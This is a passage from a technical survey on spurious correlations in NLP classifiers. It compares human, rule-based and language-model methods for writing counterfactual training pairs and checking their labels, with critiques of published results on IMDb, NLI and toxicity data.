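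the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label $y_k$. They counted a pattern as used if the average fell by more than three percentage points and the drop was significant at the 1% level.

By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Five of the ten show the range (the shifts are averages over three training runs):

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Mean shift, in points | Pairs tested | Counted as used by |
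|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

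A strong correlation needn't lead a classifier to use a pattern, but the pattern in the last row is a poor example of this. Ravuru and Srivastava treat it as one because it failed the test despite having the highest odds ratio of the ten patterns. Its shift is slightly larger than that of the pattern above it, which passed for BERT. With only 27 pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so whether the classifiers use this pattern is an open question.

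Some of the positive results are also less certain than they look. When several patterns occur in one example, the edit removes them together, and the whole shift is attributed to each one. In an example about temples in Nepal, a single rewrite removed four patterns. It also changed "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may" to "Hindu and Buddhist temples cannot", and "no one knows" to "is unknown". The code for negation checks for "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted the negation as removed.

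Edits can also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and, counting strictly, found five that did, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten changes the correct label, even a perfect classifier would lower its average probability for the old label by up to ten percentage points, which is as large as many of the shifts in the table.

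This matters less for toxicity, where the reviewer found only one changed label in 50 and the shifts ranged from 24 to 67 points. Removing several patterns at once probably inflates those shifts, because a comment that mentions a group may also contain an insult. But when Ravuru and Srivastava removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still passed for BERT, with only interjections failing.

### The sentiment result

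On sentiment, none of the testable patterns passed, out of 5 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and 8 on IMDb. The average shifts were 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as the correct outcome, but their two explanations are inconsistent. In the main text, they point out that the patterns are lists of opinion words, such as "terrible" and "superb", which correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. In the appendix, they describe the same patterns as correlations that the classifier has learned to ignore.

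BERT probably uses words like "terrible" when it judges a film review. In another experiment, they erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that correspond to these patterns, and accuracy on IMDb fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The erasure may also have removed much other information about sentiment, but the drop is hard to explain if BERT ignores such words.

The design of the edits offers a simpler explanation. Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so if it removed "terrible", some other sign of displeasure had to remain or replace it. IMDb reviews are long, and negative ones usually contain several such signs. A classifier that uses all of them will barely change its output when one is removed.

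A shift near zero can therefore mean that the classifier ignores a feature or that the rest of the text carries the same information. A large shift doesn't show whether the feature is relevant to the label. In the toxicity experiment, the largest shift came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are about as relevant to toxicity as "terrible" is to sentiment. UNMASK can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should use it.

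### Deciding whether a feature is relevant

The knowledge of the task that Eisenstein calls for can be less than a complete theory of how people write reviews. It's enough to know, for example, that actors' names shouldn't affect the verdict on a film, even if some actors mostly appear in good ones.

Part of this judgment can be automated. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a classifier to separate spurious words from genuine ones, using estimates of each word's effect on the label. People still had to sort a small number of words by hand to train it, but the classifier could then be applied to new kinds of text.

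*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* makes the judgment more precise with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that, in a text with both the feature and the label, replacing the feature with something else that fits changes the correct label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to a text with neither gives it the label.

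The name "Spielberg" has low necessity and low sufficiency for positive sentiment. The sentence "the movie is brilliant" has high sufficiency, since adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive. "Not" has high necessity but low sufficiency for contradiction in NLI. Both probabilities are averages over contexts, and exceptions are easy to find. A film title doesn't indicate quality in most reviews, but it does in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

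A feature that scores low on both is a suitable attribute to hold fixed, and an editor can also vary it freely in label-preserving pairs. The word "not" needs different treatment, because deleting it while keeping the old label usually produces a mislabeled example. It's better to keep "not" and change the label by editing other words. For example, "The shop is not open on Sundays" contradicts the premise "The shop is open every day", while "The shop is not closed on Sundays" follows from it. Both hypotheses contain "not", so the word alone can't predict the label, but a classifier still has to read it to label either one correctly.

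The result depends on which other words the editor changes. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is a similar feature, necessary for many entailments but not sufficient. BERT recognized 82.5% of the high-overlap non-entailments in MNLI, but only 12.9% of those in HANS, a test set that uses constructions rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". A classifier trained on pairs written around a partly relevant feature learns only about the constructions in those pairs.

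### How much effect a partly relevant feature should have

Some IMDb reviews include a rating such as "8/10". Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, describe a negative review whose high rating misleads the classifier. In another review, the wording is ambiguous and "8/10" is the best clue to what the reviewer thought. Training the classifier to ignore ratings would help with the first review but hurt with the second.

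They propose estimating how much the feature changes the correct label on average, then training the classifier so that the feature has that much effect on its predictions. An ordinary classifier's estimate is unreliable because it includes the influence of words that accompany the feature. Their method corrects for this by giving more weight to texts where the feature is unexpected, such as a comment with "kill" but no other violent language. On artificial data with a true effect of 50 points, the ordinary estimate with BERT was off by about 17 points and the corrected one by 1.5.

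A program then adds or removes the feature in the training texts, and it changes the label more often when the estimated effect is larger. This gets the effect right on average, but nobody reads the edited texts, so any single label may be wrong.

Bansal and Sharma compared this with setting the effect to zero. They divided the test texts into four groups by label and by whether the feature was present. They reported overall accuracy and the unweighted average of the four groups' accuracies, which gives more weight to the rare texts that go against the correlation.

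| BERT trained with | Artificial feature: overall / group average | "Kill" in toxicity data: overall / group average | Ratings on IMDb: overall / group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.8% / 51.0% | 79.4% / 65.2% | 89.0% / 56.3% |
| Zero effect | 87.0% / 52.0% | 78.9% / 65.9% | 89.3% / 68.0% |
| Estimated effect | 87.6% / 52.4% | 79.7% / 66.3% | 89.4% / 63.4% |

Training with the estimated effect did better than training with zero effect on both toxicity datasets, but by less than one point, even for the artificial feature, whose true effect was certainly not zero. On IMDb, overall accuracy was practically the same, but zero effect had the better group average and got 33% of negative reviews with a high rating right, against 15% for the estimated effect. The argument for keeping a partly relevant feature's effect is sound, but these results don't show that setting it to zero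 in training does much harm.

However, deleting the feature from every text can lower overall accuracy. On IMDb, removing the ratings lowered it to 78.7% but raised the group average to 76.8%. The better choice depends on whether ratings will accompany verdicts as reliably in the texts the classifier is later used on as they do in IMDb.

### What invariance requires

If an attribute has no bearing on the label, the natural goal is for changes to it to have no effect on the classifier's output. Veitch and colleagues call a classifier *counterfactually invariant* to an attribute $Z$ if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$ of $Z$. Such a classifier can use only the parts of a text that $Z$ doesn't influence.

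Without pairs, training has to enforce a statistical constraint instead, and the right one depends on the direction of causation. Suppose that reviewers' verdicts cause their texts, and that 70 of 100 horror reviews are negative but only 30 of 100 romance reviews are. A perfect classifier reproduces those counts, so its predictions differ by genre overall but not among reviews with the same verdict. The right constraint is therefore that predictions are independent of genre within each label, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. Requiring the same share of negative predictions for both genres would force at least 40 mistakes in the 200 reviews.

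When the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the right constraint is that predictions be independent of the attribute overall, $f(X) \perp Z$. Suppose the attribute is sentiment, books get more positive reviews than shoes, and people who buy books are also quicker to vote a review helpful. A classifier that uses only the parts of the text that sentiment doesn't influence will have the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews. This independence doesn't hold among the reviews voted helpful. A review may be voted helpful because it is well written or just because it is about a book, so the badly written ones in this group are more likely to be about books, and therefore more likely to be positive. Requiring independence within each label would penalize a classifier that is already invariant.

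If the link instead comes from selection, for example because the data include only reviews that meet some condition, the constraint within labels can also be correct here.

Veitch and colleagues found that the wrong constraint can do harm. In an experiment on Amazon reviews, BERT had to predict whether a product was clothing and ignore the review's sentiment. The product shapes the text, so the constraint within labels applies. It made predictions less sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, while the overall constraint made them more sensitive. On MNLI, the label again causes the text, because annotators wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. The constraint within labels improved *worst-group accuracy*, which is accuracy on the combination of label and attribute (here, the presence of negation) where the classifier does worst. The overall constraint did not improve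 it.

Training on pairs removes the need to choose a constraint, but the direction of causation still affects which label the edited text should get. If the label causes the text, the editor writes the same verdict about a film of another genre, so the original label is still correct. If readers assign the label after reading the text, an edit to $Z$ may change something they respond to. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write more, and readers may find the extra detail helpful. In that case, someone has to read the edited text and label it again.

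Invariance can also discard useful information here. A classifier that is invariant to sentiment must ignore any detail that came from the writer's enthusiasm, even if readers everywhere value it. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide whether such a link is spurious for the purpose at hand.

### Choosing the kind of pair

Feder and colleagues distinguish two ways of testing a classifier with edited texts. In an invariance test, the edit shouldn't affect the label, and in a sensitivity test, a small edit should reverse it. Training on pairs with the same label teaches the classifier to ignore the edited attribute, while training on pairs with opposite labels teaches it to respond to the edit.

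Label-preserving pairs are suitable when the classifier uses a known feature that doesn't affect the correct label in the texts being edited. Label-changing pairs can be made without knowing which features are spurious. They are also suitable when a feature is partly relevant and should stay fixed while the text around it changes. Using both makes sense when a known feature is irrelevant in some texts and important in others.

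Swapping an identity word preserves the toxicity label of some comments but can change the label of others. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Both sentences are harmless, so they make a good label-preserving pair. But "That's so gay" uses the identity word as an insult, and "That's so straight" doesn't. Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals* and warn that treating the two versions alike can harm the more vulnerable group. They expect few asymmetric pairs among harmless comments, so one variant of their training required equal outputs only when the original comment was harmless.

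A word's estimated effect on the label is a poor guide to whether to change the word or hold it fixed. Bansal and Sharma found that "gay" raised the chance of a toxic label in CivilComments by 22 percentage points, more than "racist" (15) and far more than "guys" (0.1). They suspect that the annotators were biased. Some of the effect may also come from comments that use the word as an insult, and an average can't separate the two. Training a classifier to reproduce the 22-point effect would extend any bias in the labels to harmless comments.

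Suppressing identity words everywhere can also make a classifier worse at recognizing toxic comments. Ravuru and Srivastava used a method without pairs to correct a classifier for the patterns they had found. For all eight identity groups, it did better on harmless comments but worse on toxic ones than versions corrected for patterns from simpler searches. This is a reason to add label-changing pairs that keep the identity word but remove the attack.

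For a toxicity classifier that reacts to identity words, the decisions might look like this:

| Seed text | What makes it toxic or harmless | What to do | Edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some people are gay." (harmless) | Nothing in it attacks anyone | Swap the identity word, keep the label | "Some people are straight." (harmless) |
| "Gay people are disgusting." (toxic) | The attack, whichever group it names | Keep the identity word, remove the attack, change the label | "Gay people are welcome." (harmless) |
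| "That's so gay." (toxic) | The identity word, used as an insult | Don't copy the label to a swapped version; have a person label it or leave it out | "That's so straight." (needs its own label) |
| "The mayor is an idiot." (toxic) | The insult | Replace the insult, change the label | "The mayor is a lawyer." (harmless) |
| "I want to kill him." (toxic) | "Kill" together with its object | Keep "kill", change the object and the label | "I want to kill time." (harmless) |

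## Producing the pairs: human editors, rules and language models

People, word lists and language models can all be used to rewrite a text, for example to reverse a review's sentiment without changing its genre. Crowd workers earned 65 cents per text for this in 2019, and a prompted language model can now do it for a small fraction of a cent. Price matters because a classifier may need thousands of pairs. The mistakes also matter, and they differ between the three methods.

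### Human editors

Researchers usually compare later methods with the human edits collected by Kaushik and colleagues. They recruited editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. They dropped the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half of them positive. Two workers edited each review, with instructions to make the new label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

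Over four weeks the researchers read every edited review. They rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment hadn't changed. For 60 seed reviews they approved no edited version, which left 2,440 pairs. Each pair contains one edited version, chosen at random.

Natural language inference (NLI) took more work per seed because a worker can edit either the premise or the hypothesis, and can aim for either of the two other labels. Each of the 2,500 seeds from SNLI therefore needed four edited versions. Three other workers checked the label of every version, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They kept a seed only if all four versions were valid, and discarded about 9% of the data.

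In pilot runs, editing a review took about five minutes and editing an NLI sentence took about four. Workers received $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the whole study cost $10,778. It produced about 11,500 usable edited texts, at roughly $0.94 each including checks and unused versions.

The editors reversed reviews in many ways. They swapped or inserted adjectives, weakened praise with phrases like "only slightly", and put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to suggest sarcasm. Two of the eight common types show how little of this a list of opposites would catch:

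- **Turning a fact into a hope.** "The world of Atlantis [...] is fantastic" became "is supposed to be fantastic". The word of praise is still there.
- **Changing the rating.** "3 stars out of 10" became "8 stars out of 10", while the "worst" scene in a sports movie became the "wildest".

For NLI, editors often changed numbers, people or places, or removed a detail. One premise described an elderly woman pushing a wheelchair in a crowd, so the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" followed from it. An editor changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, which made the hypothesis neutral.

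Some edits fit the label but made little sense. One editor changed a premise about a woman in a cycling competition by making it a competition "for people above 7 ft", so that the hypothesis "A tall person on a bike" would follow. In another pair, the edited hypothesis reads "He has a conversation on her phone outdoors".

Editors also disagreed about where to make changes. Kaushik and colleagues compared the positions at which each review's two editors had replaced or inserted words. On average, both editors had changed 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them had changed. At that rate, two editors who each changed ten places in a review would have about four in common. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16.2% for those of more than 300.

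This can happen even when editors work carefully, because the verdict of a long review appears in many places and an editor can reverse it without changing all of them. The words one person changed are therefore an incomplete list of the words that matter, and a second editor would have changed others.

### Whether an edit costs less than a new example

Editing an existing text may cost less than writing one from scratch. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) tested how much that saving would be worth for BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. Crowd workers changed a question so that its answer flipped, adding or removing at most four words. They kept writing versions until a trained RoBERTa model was unsure about one. Other workers answered the new questions, first with all versions of a question side by side and then one at a time, and the researchers removed any without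 a clear answer. This process expanded about 4,000 original questions into 17,000.

Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edited one $r$ units. A group made up of one seed and $c-1$ edits then costs $1+(c-1)r$, and a budget $b$ pays for

$$C = \frac{b}{1+(c-1)r}$$

groups. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and assumed that a new one would cost $0.60, so $r$ is about 1/3. With three edits per seed, a group of four costs 2 units. The price of 1,500 new questions therefore buys 750 groups, or 3,000 questions. At $r = 0.6$ it buys about 2,140.

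They found that groups of edits made a better training set for the same money when $r$ was 0.6 or lower. When edits cost as much as new questions, models trained on either kind of set performed about equally well on two of the three test sets. The estimate of 1/3 is shaky because the $0.60 is a guess at a typical price, not what BoolQ cost.

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) measured annotation time in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* and found that giving annotators text to edit didn't reduce it. Their 19 professional annotators wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. The text boxes were empty in one version of the task, held a copy of the premise in another, and held a similar sentence from Wikipedia in a third. Annotators took three to four minutes per premise in every version. Reading the premise and thinking of a suitable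 hypothesis probably took most of that time, and text to edit doesn't help much with either.

The filled boxes did improve the data in another way, because editing a copy of the premise largely removed the link between negation words and contradiction. For example, one annotator changed "promote" to "demote" to contradict a sentence about a view believed to promote a right. But models trained on the edited hypotheses did no better on other language tasks than models trained on the ordinary ones.

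These studies concern tasks in which somebody has to write every example. Film reviewers, by contrast, write for free and attach a rating that can serve as the label. An edited review costs 65 cents or more, so it is worth paying for only if it breaks a correlation that more ordinary reviews would repeat.

### Replacing words by rule

Before it can replace opinion words with antonyms, Wang and Culotta's program has to find them, and a large weight in a classifier is not enough to go by. The program therefore looks for near-identical sentences with opposite labels. The procedure has five steps:

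1. Train a simple classifier on the seed texts and take the words with the largest weights, about 200 per dataset.
2. For each word, compare the sentences that contain it with sentences of the opposite label that contain another high-weight word. Leave out the high-weight word on each side and measure how similar the remaining words are, using BERT's internal representation of them.
3. Keep the word if its best match scores above 0.95.
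4. Look up the word's antonyms and keep those whose weight in the classifier has the opposite sign. If there are none, try the antonyms of its synonyms.
5. In each seed text, replace every word on the list with an antonym and reverse the label. Skip texts that contain no listed word.

For example, "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" scored 0.977. The two sentences differ in little besides "amazing" and "boring", so those words probably account for the opposite labels.

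The procedure selected 32 words on IMDb, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them (84%). On reviews of Kindle books, they agreed with 19 of 23 (83%). But when the annotators went through the whole IMDb vocabulary, they marked more than 280 such words, so the procedure found only about a tenth of them.

The matching step can also misidentify opinion words. If "A horror film" came from a negative review and "A romantic film" from a positive one, the two would match almost perfectly, and "horror" would be added to the list of opinion words. The program would then change the film's genre, which it should hold fixed.

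A person can select the words instead, which takes far less work than editing reviews. In Wang and Culotta's experiments, accuracy on human-edited reviews stopped improving once the list had about 100 hand-picked words. Marking that many takes an afternoon at most, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' workers edited more than 1,000 reviews for the training set alone.

A good word list doesn't guarantee good edits, because the program ignores how a word is used in its sentence. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) shows two such failures. In the first, a negative review calls it "amazing" that the filmmakers "had the guts" to use the title *Wuthering Heights*. The program changed "amazing" to "unimpressive" and labeled the result positive, although the sentence still condemns the film. In the second, a player "had to rent a Dreamcast" to try a game and can't wait to buy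 it for another console. The program changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately" and labeled this enthusiastic sentence negative.

Errors like these are worse than clumsy sentences because they add mislabeled examples to the training data. The program reverses the label whether or not the edit has changed the meaning.

### Early language-model editors

Language models could change more than single words. Polyjuice (2021) made small edits for any task and let the user choose the type of change, but people had to label the results. CORE (2022) retrieved related text and used it to guide the edits.

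Howard and colleagues gave up the requirement that edits be minimal. They wanted a new sentence about the same things with the opposite verdict, and they built it from three parts. A program first extracts the concepts in the seed sentence, such as "movie" and "plot devices", which are mostly nouns and carry little sentiment. A version of the language model GPT-2 that has trained only on positive sentences (or only on negative ones) then writes the new sentence. A search procedure steers the writing so that the concepts appear. It looks for the sentence $y$ that maximizes

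$$p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m}(1 - C_j),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the one-sided model gives to $y$ after an opening $x$ taken from the seed, and $C_j$ is 1 if the $j$th concept appears in $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. Because $\lambda$ is large, leaving out a concept costs more than writing a slightly less probable sentence.

This worked well for the Dreamcast sentence. The new version keeps the opening about renting the console and ends with "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox". The *Wuthering Heights* sentence shows the weakness of checking only that words appear. Its concepts included "guts", "heights" and "people", and one version begins "But the film guts its source material", with "guts" now a verb. That version also mentions the director Jean Renoir, who isn't in the seed. Howard and colleagues judged it positive, but it shares little with the original beyond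 the required words.

The search was also too slow for whole reviews, so they worked with single sentences.

### Rebuilding a text from triples

Newer methods prompt a general-purpose language model instead of training a special one. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *CoBA*, have GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, break a text into short statements of the form subject, predicate, object. From "I love In-N-Out. Their burger feels incredibly fresh" it extracts two such triples:

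- (I, love, In-N-Out)
- (Their burger, feels, incredibly fresh)

The model then edits the triples. To make this text negative, it might change "love" to "avoid" and "incredibly fresh" to "stale". Finally, it writes a new text from the full set of triples.

Five classifiers trained on the original data determine which triples to change. Each lists the five words that most influenced its prediction for the text. Words that most of the classifiers list count as decisive for the label, and the other listed words count as possible sources of spurious correlation. The language model changes triples with decisive words and leaves those with suspect words alone. A program shuffles the other triples and deletes a few at random to vary the new text's wording and structure. It also swaps gendered words.

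Jin and colleagues use several classifiers because a single one can be wrong about which words matter. In a positive review of a Nancy Drew film, BERT gave the most importance to "Nancy", while a smaller relative of BERT gave the most to "enjoyed". Fewer than one in ten IMDb reviews had a word that four classifiers all ranked among their top five.

A majority vote filters out the quirks of individual classifiers, but it is weak evidence that a word is relevant, because all five classifiers learn from the same data. If horror films mostly get bad reviews in that data, all five may pick "horror", and the program will treat the word as decisive. If only one classifier ranks a real opinion word highly, the program will treat that word as possibly spurious.

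The language-model calls cost very little. Jin and colleagues put the cost of extracting the triples at about $0.0005 per text, and the total for IMDb at around $2. These figures are inconsistent, since 25,000 training reviews at $0.0005 each would cost $12.50. Even $0.0005 per text is less than a thousandth of what Kaushik and colleagues paid per revision, although neither of Jin and colleagues' figures includes the computing needed to train five classifiers and rank their words.

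The typical fault is lost detail, because a triple has no natural place for irony, emphasis or the way one sentence qualifies another. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such losses could create new spurious patterns, but they didn't measure how accurately the model extracts triples or rebuilds texts from them.

### Editing until a classifier agrees

Prompting a language model once often fails to change the label, especially when the label depends on the whole text. When prompted to turn a technology story into sports news, one model changed the headline "IBM Claims Computing Crown" to "IBM Claims Tennis Crown" and described the company as a "tennis giant". A trained classifier still classified the result as technology.

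*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, a method that gives a language model a text, its current label and the desired one, and instructs it to change as little as possible. A BERT classifier then labels the new version. If the classifier doesn't output the desired label, the language model gets feedback and revises its attempt, up to five times.

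The feedback can take three forms. It can be the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a list of the words that most influenced the prediction, or a written critique by the language model itself. How much revision a text needed depended heavily on the task. With the largest of the three language models, LLaMA 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Task | Average number of revisions | Texts whose predicted label changed |
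|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.01 | 99–100% |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.80 | 85–98% |
| NLI, editing the hypothesis | 2.41 | 60–68% |
| NLI, editing the premise | 2.75 | 52–59% |

The ranges cover the different kinds of feedback. For film reviews, the first attempt was nearly always enough, so the loop added almost nothing. For NLI, the loop left a third or more of the predictions unchanged.

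Much of the benefit seems to come from having more attempts. When the smallest language model edited the premises of NLI examples, repeated attempts without feedback changed the prediction for 51% of them. Pointing out the words selected by a standard measure of importance raised this to 59%, but pointing out random words raised it to 67%. Stopping at the first success also matters. With confidence as feedback, the success rate on IMDb fell from 96% to 68% when the model had to keep revising after succeeding, because later revisions undid edits that had worked.

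The bigger problem for training data is that iFlip tests whether the classifier's prediction has changed, whereas a training pair needs the correct label to change. Wang and colleagues designed iFlip partly to explain classifiers, and a changed prediction is the right goal for that. Their instructions to human raters illustrate the difference with an invented sentence about a company that reports lower profits "this sports quarter". A classifier might label it as sports, but it is still business news.

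The loop can also reject a correct edit. In one NLI example, the model had to change the premise to contradict the hypothesis "The girl is outside". Its first attempt, with the girl "inside playing with a pink scooter", was correct, but BERT labeled the pair neutral, so the loop rejected the edit and kept going. Three revisions later, the premise had the girl "indoors riding a pink scooter", and BERT labeled the pair an entailment.

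An edit that passes isn't always small, either. In another run, the model changed a hypothesis about a man making designs in the dirt outside to one about a man "carefully cleaning a spotless carpet indoors". BERT classified this as a contradiction, so it passed, but the edit kept few of the original words.

Feedback about influential words is also risky, because if the classifier has learned a spurious correlation, the list may include words that the edit should leave unchanged. For example, if the classifier relies on "horror", the list will include it, and the language model may change the genre.

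### One review edited three ways

Jin and colleagues print a negative IMDb review of a film by a director named Penn, with a human edit and a CoBA edit that are both meant to be positive. The antonym column below shows what Wang and Culotta's procedure would do to the review if its word list paired "great" with "terrible" and contained none of the review's other words.

| Seed review (negative) | Human editor | Antonym substitution | CoBA |
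|---|---|---|---|
| We "almost care" about the characters | We "truly care" | No change | We "genuinely care" |
| There is "no real motivation" for the brother's behavior | There is "real motivation" | No change | There is "no motivation" |
| The time line "is screwed up" | It "is accurate" | No change | It "is screwed up" |
| The film is set in 1963, but the music is from the late 60s or early 70s | The music is from the early 60s | No change | No change |
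| Penn lets a powerful climax "slip away" | Penn "seizes it" | No change | Penn "delivers effectively" |
| "worth the watch, but not great" | "worth the watch, and pretty great" | "worth the watch, but not terrible" | "it is great" and "definitely worth the watch" |

The antonym version fails. It keeps every complaint in the original, but the program would label it positive because one word changed.

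The human editor reversed every complaint and kept the sentences in their original order, so the two texts line up almost phrase by phrase. But the editor also changed facts about the film, such as whether its music came from the right decade, that don't depend on whether the reviewer enjoyed it. The edited text therefore describes a better film as well as a happier viewer. This is probably harmless for a sentiment classifier, since accurate period detail counts in a film's favor.

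CoBA changed the verdict but kept most of the facts. Its version is arguably the more realistic description of how someone could like the same film. Jin and colleagues consider this an advantage because a positive review full of complaints lies close to the border between the classes, so the classifier can learn from it where that border is.

The drawback is that "screwed up" now appears in one negative and one positive review, so the phrase loses its weight, like "good" in He's four-sentence example. CoBA also reordered the review and added a remark about "interesting elements in the story", so the texts differ in several ways unrelated to sentiment. A classifier could learn these differences too if they recur across many pairs.

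### Human and model edits compared

Wang and colleagues compared how well the edits work as training data, which can't be judged by counting changed phrases. They trained classifiers on the original texts alone, the originals plus human edits, or the originals plus iFlip edits. The iFlip edits in the table below are by OLMo2-7B, the smallest of their three language models. Each cell gives accuracy on the original test texts, then on human-edited test texts.

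| Training texts | IMDb | SNLI, hypothesis edited | SNLI, premise edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.9% / 50.1% | 40.9% / 33.9% | 40.9% / 33.4% |
| With human edits | 92.7% / 91.3% | 58.4% / 57.0% | 42.3% / 50.9% |
| With iFlip edits (range over six feedback settings) | 87.9–93.1% / 71.1–90.9% | 37.5–44.1% / 33.8–36.9% | 37.4–40.4% / 27.0–33.0% |

Wang and colleagues describe the human edits as "marginally stronger", which is fair for film reviews but understates their advantage in NLI. For film reviews, the best model edits came within half a point of the human ones on both tests. For NLI, human edits of hypotheses raised accuracy on the original test by more than 17 points, while the best iFlip setting raised it by about three. Model edits of premises made the classifier worse than no edits. Even with hypotheses edited by the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy on human-edited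 test examples reached 41.1% at best, against 57.0% with human edits.

The baseline in this comparison is suspiciously weak. It scored 40.9% on SNLI, not far above guessing among three labels, while Kaushik and colleagues' BERT reached 72.2% after training on about 1,670 original SNLI pairs. On the human-edited film reviews, the baseline scored 50.1%, while their BERT scored 82.2% after training on 1,700 original reviews. A better-trained classifier would have less to gain from either kind of edit, so it may not improve by as much. The ranking on NLI is more believable because it is consistent with the failures of the editing loop on the same task.

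Other comparisons favor the models. In Jin and colleagues' tests, BERT reached 95.4% accuracy on IMDb and 90.1% on SNLI when trained with CoBA edits, compared with 93.2% and 88.0% with human edits. The difference may partly reflect the number of edits, since the human edits cover only a small part of each dataset and a program can edit all of it. Howard and colleagues found that their loose edits beat human edits on most out-of-distribution tests of sentiment, but human edits did better on test reviews that people had edited. That may partly be because crowd workers wrote both the training and the test edits under the same instructions, making them similar in style.

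For sentiment, there is little reason left to pay people to write every edit. On NLI, human editors still did better in the one direct comparison, but OLMo2-7B and LLaMA 3.3 are weak by the standards of late 2026, and a current model might do considerably better. A mixed approach, in which a model writes the edits and people check them, could also save money, because at Kaushik and colleagues' rates one check cost less than a quarter as much as one revision.

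## Checking that a pair changed only what it should

The first thing to check in an edited text is its label, because a mislabeled pair does harm even if the edit is otherwise clean. The next things to check are the size of the edit, whether the attributes that should have stayed the same did, and whether editing left traces in the text.

### The label

The usual measure is the *label-flip rate*, the share of edited texts whose correct label differs from the seed's:

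$$\text{LFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[y_i' \neq y_i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the seed's label, $y_i'$ is the correct label of the edited text, and the bracket equals 1 when the two differ. The rate should be close to 100% for label-changing pairs and close to zero for label-preserving ones. With three labels, as in NLI, it's better to count matches with the intended label, because the formula still counts a flip when an editor aims for a contradiction but produces a neutral example.

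Some researchers, including Wang and colleagues (iFlip), use the same name for the share of edits that change a classifier's prediction. For training data, someone has to determine the correct label.

The classifier that the pairs are meant to fix is an unreliable way to check whether an edit changed only what it should. Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of neural network, on the original reviews alone. It correctly labeled only 55.7% of the edited test reviews, so using it as a filter would have discarded 44% of edits that the researchers had read and approved. More training data doesn't solve the problem. BERT, trained on 500,000 original SNLI sentence pairs, still mislabeled 46% of the test examples with an edited premise. The discarded texts would often be the most useful ones, such as a positive horror review that the classifier labels negative because of its genre.

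A general-purpose language model is the obvious alternative. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist*, compared 15 judge models with 90 people, who labeled samples of edits made by five language models. Judges that came from a different model family than the editor, and had not trained on the dataset in question, matched people best. Judges trained on the dataset matched them worst, even though they were generally the most accurate on ordinary test texts. The results for edits by Llama3-70B, made with one of the two methods tested, show how much depends on the task:

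| Who judged the edits | News topics | Film-review sentences | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% flipped | 42% | 100% |
| Llama3-70B itself | 63% | 86% | 84% |
| Phi4-14B, from another family | 64% | 85% | 77% |
| BERT, trained on the dataset | 46% | 79% | 69% |

Even the best judges differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average, and the paper concludes that people need to stay involved. But the human labels may be part of the problem. On NLI, people judged that every sampled edit had changed the label, for all five editors and both methods. That would be 450 edits without a failure, which is hard to believe for a task where edits fail so often. The paper suggests that inserted keywords may have swayed the annotators.

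Some edited texts have no correct label. In one model's attempt to turn a baseball report into business news, the pitcher Randy Johnson struck out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters". A judge model identified Johnson as a baseball player but still labeled the text "business". A human reviewer should discard such a text.

Flip rates also can't show whether a judge is right about individual pairs. Phi4 and the human annotators both found a 64% flip rate for news, but they may have counted different edits as flips. Ravuru and Srivastava tested judges item by item on 1,350 NLI examples from ChaosNLI, a dataset of deliberately hard cases with 100 human labels each. Qwen3-32B, the judge they chose for UNMASK, agreed with the human majority 80.3% of the time. Five other models scored between 66.7% and 81.6%.

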